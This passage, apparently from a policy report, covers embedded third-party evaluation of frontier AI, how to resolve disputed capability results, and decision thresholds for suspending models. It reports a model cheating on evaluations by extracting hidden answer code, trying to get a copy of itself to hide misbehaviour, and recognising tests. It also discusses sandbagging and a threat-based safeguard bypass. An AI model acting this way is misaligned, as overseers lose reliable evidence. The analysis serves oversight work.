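An assessment that METR published on 5 November illustrates what deep access can achieve. Anthropic says the project began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on tests, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it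 had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Those are plausible reasons not to publish the details, but they don't justify withholding them from an oversight body that can protect secrets.

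OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them.

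OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

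These projects are useful, but they don't give evaluators the access an employee has. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story, reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

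thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition of Apollo's. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. On the published terms, that seems right.

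### Who pays the evaluators

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture, and the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic wrote in its October post that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its consultants would still have reason to protect a growing business. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

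METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Transluce isn't taking payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the soft pressure that Saurous described, because both groups still depend on the companies for access. A levy on developers, paid to an independent fund that chose the evaluators, would solve both problems, but someone would have to enforce it.

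### Whether evaluators may go to a government

An embedded evaluator might discover a dangerous capability months before launch. Whether the evaluator may then tell a government depends on the contract.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI may ask for redactions before publication, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that exist only inside the company. An early warning would be most valuable for these models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The published terms do not give Transluce the right to take findings to a government without OpenAI's permission.

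METR is in a stronger position at Anthropic. If it finds a dangerous capability, it can publish its conclusion for officials to read. But officials would probably also need the evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and the public descriptions of METR's access don't include a right to share it with them, though unpublished contracts may. California's whistleblower law would probably not help, because it protects developers' employees and an embedded evaluator works for another organization.

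A contract clause letting Transluce show confidential findings to a named oversight body, which other outside testers also need, would fix much of this. Transluce already has to prepare an unredacted version for OpenAI's board committee and could send the same document to CAISI or UK AISI. The clause should also cover internal models and should not require the company's consent for each disclosure. Companies could reasonably object that another copy increases the risk of a leak, and that CAISI is part of the department that ordered Fable 5 off the market. Letting officials read the document at the developer's offices could address the first objection. The second would be harder to answer while CAISI's staff report informally to the White House.

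## Checking evidence that is disputed or hard to repeat

A developer and an outside tester may disagree about what a model can do, even when the tester has had the model, the records and plenty of time. Suppose the developer of Model N, from the invented evidence file, runs the security firm's 40 attack tasks itself. The firm reported 12 successes without safeguards, but the developer gets 2. If both had the same chance of success, a gap that large would appear less than one time in a hundred, so the two tests probably differed. The oversight body should find the difference before it decides whom to believe.

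### Six sources of disagreement

| Source | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate how often equal odds would produce the gap, and add runs if it would happen often |
| Model version | Compare file hashes and active safeguards, then run both tests on one build |
| Elicitation | Swap setups, so that each side uses the other's prompts, tools and budget |
| Scoring | Apply both sides' scoring rules to the same logs |
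| Comparator | Give each comparator the same tasks, tools and effort |
| Meaning of the result | Ask each side to write down what result would change its mind |

The records and logs are a sensible place to start, because checking them requires no new runs. The firm's score for Model N with safeguards was 1 of 40, close to the developer's 2, so the developer may have left the safeguards on.

Version differences are easy to miss when two builds share a name, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview did. Only the later one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Testers using different checkpoints could therefore have reported conflicting but accurate results for "Mythos Preview".

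AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an example of how elicitation affects results. In one set of hacking tasks, the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens each time so that it can compare results over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who kept the limit and one who removed it would disagree about how reliably the model can do that task, even though neither made a mistake.

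A missing comparator can also cause a dispute, as the retests after the June order against Claude Fable 5 showed. If the two sides still disagree after all these checks, they probably accept the same numbers but draw different conclusions from them.

### What a failed repetition proves

In AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to estimate the range of plausible success rates from a small number of runs. For an observed rate *r* in *n* runs, its limits are

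(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. A more cautious method gives 7% to 65%.

Suppose a second laboratory runs the same model ten more times and the model fails every time. If the true success rate is 11%, each run has an 89% chance of failing, and all ten will fail about 31% of the time (0.89<sup>10</sup>). If the true rate is 30%, all ten will fail only about 3% of the time. Ten failures are therefore good evidence against a rate of 30% but very weak evidence against 11%.

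If each run succeeds with probability *p*, a tester needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs, rounded up, to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a success.

| True success rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 11% | 26 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Running 299 attempts at up to 100 million tokens each could use almost 30 billion tokens. The formula also assumes the runs are independent. If a misconfigured server blocks the only way into the network, 299 failures are no more informative than one.

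If the logs are genuine and the test was sound, the model did carry out the attack, even if a second laboratory can't repeat it. Failed repetitions can only lower the estimate of how often the attack would succeed. To refute the original claim, the second laboratory would have to find a fault in the first test, such as a scoring script that counted errors as successes.

Repeating a test is a stronger check when the originally claimed success rate was high. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, which gives a Wilson interval with a lower limit of about 76%. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen less than once in a million times, so they would suggest a different model or a broken setup.

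Testers can learn more from each run if they record how far the model got. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. If a second tester's runs all stopped at step 28, they would largely support the first result even though none succeeded. If they all stopped at step 3, the tester should look for a fault in the setup. Step records also show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability being tested. When the first Mythos checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI didn't conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

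### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model kept cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

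The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's. The highest would be almost seven working weeks.

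None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, but the model may have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for software engineering it didn't do. Discarding the runs avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

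How to treat a run in which the model found the answer key depends on the claim being tested. The run should not count as evidence that the model could replace a software engineer, but it is highly relevant to whether the model can get around restrictions on a computer system. To measure engineering ability, testers would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. They could also change the instructions, since METR thinks the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat.

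METR considered none of the figures robust, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This judgement is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own data. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. It said their review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

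### A laboratory trial that both sides can cite

The best-known trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology produced results that both worried and unworried readers can cite. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

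Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This surprised most of the experts and forecasters researchers had asked for predictions. They had expected about 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish. A METR (2026) post by someone who helped run the trial reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation behind the trial, more cautiously expresses "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

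But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered people's chances of success by about a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled them. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

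A repeat of the same size probably wouldn't show whether AI helped. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.4%, a 1.42-fold increase, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. That is almost 20 times as many people as took part in the original study.

People also disagree about how well the trial represents real danger. Participants received only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never sent a model an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. A determined attacker might get more help from the models. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants didn't have to do.

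The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses the trial alongside a study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible, because a novice can get a good explanation of a procedure from a model and still be unable to keep cells alive.

The trial is weak evidence about models released in late 2026 because most participants' work used models available in mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Its baseline for what novices can do without AI will stay useful for longer. The METR post describes that baseline as a major point of disagreement before the trial. If a later trial finds that AI raises completion by 15 percentage points, officials will be able to compare that result with the baseline.

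### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

A model cannot fake a real break-in to a server if it lacks the skill, but a model with the skill may deliberately fail. A success can also mislead if the model has memorised the answers. Testers can check for memorisation, but a deliberate failure may look exactly like a failure caused by lack of skill.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this for tasks that require telling things apart. If a model notices every difference its tester notices, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would. Giving the model more time doesn't help, because it can keep up the imitation. A tester who notices finer differences might detect the imitation, so a second tester should bring different expertise or tools, not just a larger budget.

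A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. More generally, testers see only some of the situations a model will meet. If a model behaves dangerously in one situation in 10,000, testers who try 1,000 random situations will miss it about 90% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when testers can expect to encounter only around one such situation or fewer, tests of a model's outputs cannot reliably distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, even if testers adapt their questions as they go. If a model always recognises tests and behaves safely during them, the expected number is zero.

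METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. It warned that it might worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra can already avoid detection when researchers tell it to do badly on a test.

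Negative results are still useful, particularly when the danger is that criminals will misuse a model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can receive better access than criminals would have, such as permission to further train a version without safety training. If testers still can't get the model to do the task, criminals probably can't either. A model acting on its own is harder to assess, because testers have to get close to the limit of what it can do. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to show that testers had done so.

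Even when a model honestly fails a capability test, the result is reassuring only if the model would need that ability to cause harm. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would require both awareness of its situation and stealth equal to that of the best humans. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers disputed that premise. They cited the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a faulty update was approved without anyone using stealth, then crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

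The reviewers' other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, whereas a model trying to cause harm might have to hide its purpose from whoever approved its work. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that DeepMind needed better support for its premise, a weakness that rerunning the stealth tests would not have exposed.

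### Whether behavioural tests can verify safety claims

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly ask developers for evidence they cannot get from behavioural tests, which observe only what a model does. Laws and official guidance refer to the absence of hidden objectives and to limits on catastrophic capabilities. If a model conceals what testers are looking for, more tests of the same kind may not help.

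They call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. Their criticism applies to a developer who replies that its own tests found nothing, but not to a finder who has good logs of a successful attack.

The best reply is that governments accept aircraft and medical devices on evidence that the risk is low enough, without requiring proof. Good behavioural tests and a written safety argument could provide similar evidence about AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than they understand AI, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which those products operate.

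That answer is convincing for hidden objectives but less so for capabilities, because a model would have to conceal an ability from testers who use different methods, including some who train it further. Developers and evaluators have also caught current models misbehaving fairly openly. But this defence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* concludes that any purely behavioural argument that a model lacks an ability must assume the model's cooperation. A developer that relies on such an argument should state this assumption and justify it.

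Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine the inside of the model as well. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, though, the probe would flag about ten honest answers for every deceptive one. Another method, *activation patching*, replaces part of the internal activity with activity from a different input to see which parts cause a behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible in sealed hardware for smaller models, but not yet for the largest ones.

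They also acknowledge that a probe may give the same result every time without measuring anything relevant to safety, and they call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would combine probes, patching and a comparison of the model before and after safety training, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on a single method.

Looking inside a model can also help after testers have confirmed a danger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the example of a user who gets past a safeguard by threatening to delete the model. A behavioural test can show that the threat works, but not which part of the system failed or how to repair it. If the developer then blocks only the exact wording, people are likely to dispute whether it has fixed the problem.

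### A procedure for settling a dispute

If the developer of Model N did switch off the safeguards and still got only 2 successes, the first step is to preserve the evidence. The developer should immediately save the exact build it tested and the one the firm tested, and give the oversight body a hash of each. Both sides should keep all their logs, including failures, and a copy of the simulated network. Without that copy, a later test may fail for a reason unrelated to the model, such as an engineer having fixed a server.

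The two sides then agree on the test before anyone runs it. They write down the claim, the tasks, the number of runs, the budget for each run, how shortcuts will be treated and what the results will be compared with. If they dispute whether the model succeeds at a task at least 5% of the time, they need at least 59 runs. They should also pre-register what each possible result would mean.

Seth and Sankarapu's proposed protocol for internal evidence has two rules worth borrowing. First, an independent body sets minimum standards that the two sides can raise but not lower, so they can't agree on an easy test. Second, the computing budget is fixed in advance, so the developer can't ask for endless further work and the checker can't keep searching until something looks alarming.

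Testers sometimes have to change the rules after a test has begun. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one laboratory task after their trial had ended. This would normally look suspicious, but they did it before they knew which group each result came from, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour one group. Model N's testers could guard against the same suspicion by hiding which build and setup produced each log until they had settled the scoring.

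Next, both sides run the test together. The most informative design is to test each build with each side's setup (its tools and prompts), which gives four combinations. If only the firm's build scores high, whichever setup is used, the versions differ. If both builds score high, but only with the firm's setup, the developer probably didn't try hard enough to elicit the ability. To save money, the testers could concentrate on the tasks where their results differed, but they should still include some that both sides failed, because scores on tasks chosen for an earlier success tend to fall on a second run by chance alone.

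If the dispute continues, the oversight body adds a third tester. Both sides should approve this tester before they see the joint results. The third tester should first repeat the agreed test and then try its own approach. It should look for the cause of the disagreement, not cast a deciding vote. For example, if two testers fail to get the model to break into a server but the third has a sound log of the model doing so, the model can break in.

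Finally, the oversight body publishes a statement of what the sides agree on, what they still dispute, and what evidence would settle the dispute. For Model N, they might agree that the build of 2 March solved nine tasks with the firm's tools, but disagree about whether an ordinary criminal could assemble those tools. The body should publish this statement whatever the outcome, but leave out attack details. The developer may ask it to remove secrets, but should not be able to block a conclusion, a power OpenAI legally had over parts of METR's report.

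Sharing evidence and reasons may narrow the remaining disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the laboratory trial's results and each other's forecasts. The estimates could still be wrong, and some forecasters may simply have followed the others.

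This procedure suits a hacking test that runs in hours or days, but not a laboratory trial. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. If such evidence is disputed, the oversight body can't get a new trial before the launch, but it can have a second statistician repeat the analysis and independent assessors rescore any remaining samples or records.

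The METR post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. A developer might then release a model based on the quick tests and strengthen its safeguards if the next trial went badly. That would work only if the developer still controlled the model, so the proposal excludes releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

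## Deciding whether the evidence justifies intervention

Even after joint tests and a third tester, an oversight body may know only that Model N is probably dangerous, and it still has to decide what to do. Doctors have the same difficulty because, as *Rational decision making in medicine* points out, evidence comes in degrees but a doctor must either act or not act. An oversight body has more options, because it can choose a mild response or a severe one.

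### Responses from mildest to most severe

| Response | What happens | Main cost if the danger isn't real | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify defenders | Network operators, health agencies or DNA makers learn what to prepare for | Staff time and some risk of a leak | Nobody can take back a warning, but it costs little |
| Add safeguards | The developer trains the model to refuse more, or adds classifiers | The model blocks innocent requests | Easy |
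| Limit users | Only vetted customers get the capability | Lost sales, and some defenders lose a tool | Fairly easy |
| Delay release | The launch waits | Lost sales and a lost lead over competitors | The model can launch later, but the lead may be gone |
| Suspend | The developer switches off a model already on sale | Every customer's work stops | Some customers won't come back |
| Recall | Customers also stop using the copies and products they already have | As for suspension, plus replacing the model | Slow and expensive |

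The order is only approximate, since delaying an unreleased model by a week may be less of a burden than restricting a popular one to a few hundred customers. Developers also combine steps. OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training and slowed other development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

An oversight body should require more proof for steps that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. Twelve successful break-ins in a simulation justify telephoning a cyber agency, which would lose only an afternoon if the simulation turned out to be faulty, but they don't justify a recall. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors similarly may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start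 chemotherapy.

Someone who favours precaution could reply that this is the wrong way round, because the worst dangers call for the most severe steps and evidence about them is often the slowest to collect. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory, for example, took more than a year. If officials insist on strong proof that a model can help someone make a pathogen, they may not get it until there is an outbreak.

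This reply is right that a terrible and irreversible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, as the malaria example shows. The argument is most convincing when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. But officials still have to consider the downsides of acting. If describing a catastrophe were enough to get a model withdrawn, a rival could get one withdrawn without any evidence. Severe steps can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a hospital loses the tool it was using to find security holes in its network. A rule for intervening therefore has to account for the harm of intervening by mistake as well as the harm of failing to intervene.

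### A rule for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, and *C* the loss caused by intervening when it isn't. Let *H* be the harm that intervening prevents when the danger is real, minus any loss that intervening causes in that case.

An official who intervenes makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. An official who does nothing faces an expected cost of *pH*. Intervening is better when

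(1 − *p*)*C* < *pH*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *C* < *p*(*C* + *H*), and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If failing to stop a real danger would do as much harm as intervening by mistake, officials should intervene when the danger is more likely than not to be real. If it would do nine times as much harm, they should intervene when the probability is above 10%, and if it would do 99 times as much, above 1%.

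The idea entered medicine in a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. *The threshold model revisited* explains it using the value of four outcomes: a sick patient treated or untreated, and a healthy patient treated or untreated. *C* is what a healthy patient loses by being treated, and *H* is what a sick patient gains.

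*H* includes only the harm that the intervention would prevent. If several other public models could do everything the reported bypass got Claude Fable 5 to do, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm. In that case, *H* was close to zero and the threshold was close to 100%, no matter how sure officials were that the bypass worked.

The threshold for a severe step also depends on what milder steps are available. Suppose a suspension would prevent harm of 9*C*, and a new classifier would prevent 60% of that harm at a tenth of the cost. The classifier is worth adding if *p* is above about 2%. Suspension would then cost another 0.9*C* and prevent another 3.6*C* of harm, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%, compared with 10% if there were no classifier. Officials should therefore compare a severe step with the best mild one as well as with doing nothing.

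### Acting at once, doing nothing or checking first

Suppose that Model N is already on sale, no useful classifier is available, and officials think there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, a suspension would prevent harm of 9*C*. Suspending the model at once has an expected loss of 0.8*C*, because there is an 80% chance that the suspension is a mistake. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9*C*, or 1.8*C*. If these were the only choices, officials should suspend the model.

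They could also order a retest and suspend the model only if it confirms the danger. Suppose the retest is right 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. Let *d* be the share of the harm that would occur while the testers were working. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real and the retest confirms it | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 9*dC*, the harm done during the check |
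| The danger is real and the retest misses it | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 9*C*, the whole harm |
| The danger isn't real and the retest raises a false alarm | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | *C*, a mistaken suspension |
| The danger isn't real and the retest clears the model | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives 1.62*dC* + 0.18*C* + 0.08*C*, or (0.26 + 1.62*d*)*C*.

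Checking first costs less than suspending the model at once (0.8*C*) when *d*, the share of the harm that would occur during the retest, is below one third. If the harm would be spread evenly over a year and the retest takes two weeks, *d* is about 0.04 and checking first costs about 0.32*C*, less than half as much as suspending at once. If criminals are already using the model and would do half of the damage in those two weeks, checking first costs 1.07*C*, and officials should act immediately. Before a launch, *d* is close to zero unless someone steals the model or the developer uses it internally in a dangerous way.

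A retest is useful only if its result could change the decision, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says of medical tests. Here it could, because a confirmation would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 69%, and an all-clear would lower it to under 3%, below the 10% threshold for suspension. But if officials had started at 60%, an all-clear would have left the probability at 14%, still above the threshold. They would have suspended the model whatever the retest found, so they might as well suspend it without waiting for one.

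There are therefore three ranges of probability, like those *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes for doctors, who do nothing in the lowest range, test in the middle one, and treat without testing in the highest. If this retest were instant, officials should run it when *p* is between about 1% and 50%. Delay narrows this range. If a third of the harm would occur during the retest, the upper end of the range falls to 20%.

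### Restricting the model during the check

Officials can avoid much of this dilemma with a provisional measure. For example, the developer could limit Model N to vetted customers for two weeks while the testers work. Suppose this prevents all the harm that would otherwise occur during the check, and costs a share *r* of *C* if the danger isn't real. The term 1.62*dC* disappears, and the measure adds 0.8*rC* because there is an 80% chance that the danger isn't real, so the total is (0.26 + 0.8*r*)*C*.

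If the restriction costs a tenth as much as a mistaken suspension (*r* = 0.1), the total is 0.34*C*. Restricting the model during the check is better than suspending it at once as long as *r* is below about two thirds, but it is better than checking without a restriction only when *r* is less than about twice *d*. When a danger develops slowly and *d* is 0.04, even a restriction that costs a tenth of *C* is slightly worse than no restriction. Officials therefore shouldn't restrict a model automatically whenever they open an inquiry.

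The remaining 0.26*C* comes from errors in the retest. If the retest wrongly clears a dangerous model, the restriction ends and, under the formula, the full harm follows. In practice, defenders might have used the two weeks to prepare, which would reduce the harm.

The estimate of *r* also depends on the restriction ending on time. If a two-week hold lasts six months because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it, it can do as much harm as the full suspension it was meant to avoid.

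### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows *p*, *C* or *H* exactly, and this is the most serious practical problem. Even doctors, who have records of many earlier patients, have no agreed way to set the treatment threshold. Officials can still try a range of plausible values. They don't need exact ones if they would suspend the model across the whole range. If changing one of the three quantities changes the decision, they know to investigate that quantity next.

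The retest may also be less accurate than in the example. A model that deliberately fails tests is more likely to cause a wrong all-clear than a false alarm. If the retest caught only 60% of real dangers but still raised false alarms 10% of the time, the expected loss from checking first would be 0.8*C* even if it took no time, so it would be no better than acting immediately. A retest on the same simulated network as the original test may repeat the same mistake, in which case its result would add much less evidence than the formula implies.

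The formula also treats the probability of the danger and the size of the harm as independent. *The threshold model revisited* allows for cases in which they are linked. If logs showed Model N breaking into better-protected servers than anyone expected, officials would have to raise their estimates of both.

Comparing total costs doesn't show who bears them. The developer and its customers bear most of *C*, while other people may bear most of *H*. A certain loss of $1 billion also has the same expected value as a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, although a government might reasonably pay more to avoid the risk of the larger loss. It could give catastrophes extra weight in *H*, but it should say so openly.

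Finally, each decision affects the evidence available for later ones. If officials suspend models on weak evidence, rivals will submit more of it and developers may test less. Finders will stop submitting good evidence if officials ignore it. These effects are hard to quantify, but a fair procedure can limit them.

### Reasons, reply, expiry and review

A government that restricts a model should give its reasons in writing, including the exact claim, the evidence for it, the comparison with other models, and why a milder step wouldn't be enough. Officials may find while writing this that they have no comparison to offer. A written statement also gives the developer something specific to answer, unlike the "verbal evidence" that Anthropic complained of in June.

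The developer also needs to see the evidence, because it knows the model best and may recognise a faulty test. If the evidence is too sensitive to send to the whole company, officials can show it to a few employees with security clearances. Governments would have to clear those people in advance, since a background check can take longer than the emergency. Officials may need to withhold the name of whoever found the evidence, but they should still show the developer the test.

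The developer should then have a short time to reply. If no harm is imminent, it can reply before the order takes effect. In an emergency, it can reply while a provisional measure is in force. Every provisional measure should have an expiry date, so that officials have to give new reasons to extend it. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review it and have the power to lift the order.

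The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already works in a similar way. It can impose a *clinical hold*, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines as an order to delay a proposed drug trial or suspend an ongoing one. FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* explains that a hold can be complete or partial.

Under the FDA's *IND application procedures clinical hold*, the agency tries to resolve the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone, but must send a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days. The director of the division reviewing the drug typically makes the decision, so the person who stops the trial is responsible for understanding the evidence.

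To end the hold, the company sends a response that deals with every problem the agency raised. Under a 1997 law summarised in the Federal Register (1998), the FDA must answer a complete response in writing within 30 calendar days. If the reviewers think something is missing, they have 14 days to tell the company, and the 30-day period doesn't start, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018).

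During a clinical hold, no new patients may receive the drug. NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) adds that existing patients usually have to stop taking it too, although the FDA may let some continue if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. An oversight body could make a similar exception for defenders who depend on a suspended model.

The clinical hold shows that a regulator can act within hours and still owe the company an explanation, but its deadlines are too long for AI. The government lifted its order against Fable 5 after 18 days, so under the FDA's rule the order could have ended before any written explanation was due. A clinical hold also lasts until the FDA lifts it, and if the problem remains unresolved for more than a year, the trial application may become inactive. An open-ended hold may be reasonable for a drug that needs permission before anyone can test it on people,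 but AI developers generally don't need permission to release a model.

The promise to talk first is also vague. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that when the agency wrote the rule in 1987, several commenters asked for stronger safeguards and a better appeals process. One objected that an attempt to resolve the matter could mean anything from a casual telephone call to a formal meeting. The calls between the White House and Anthropic on 12 June would arguably have met such a requirement.

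For AI, a government could keep the telephone order but shorten the other time limits. It might send a one-page explanation within a day and the evidence within three days, and give the developer a week to reply. The hold would lapse after 14 days unless the reviewer agreed in writing to renew it. Fourteen days is long enough to repeat most hacking tests, but not a laboratory trial.

### When developers act together

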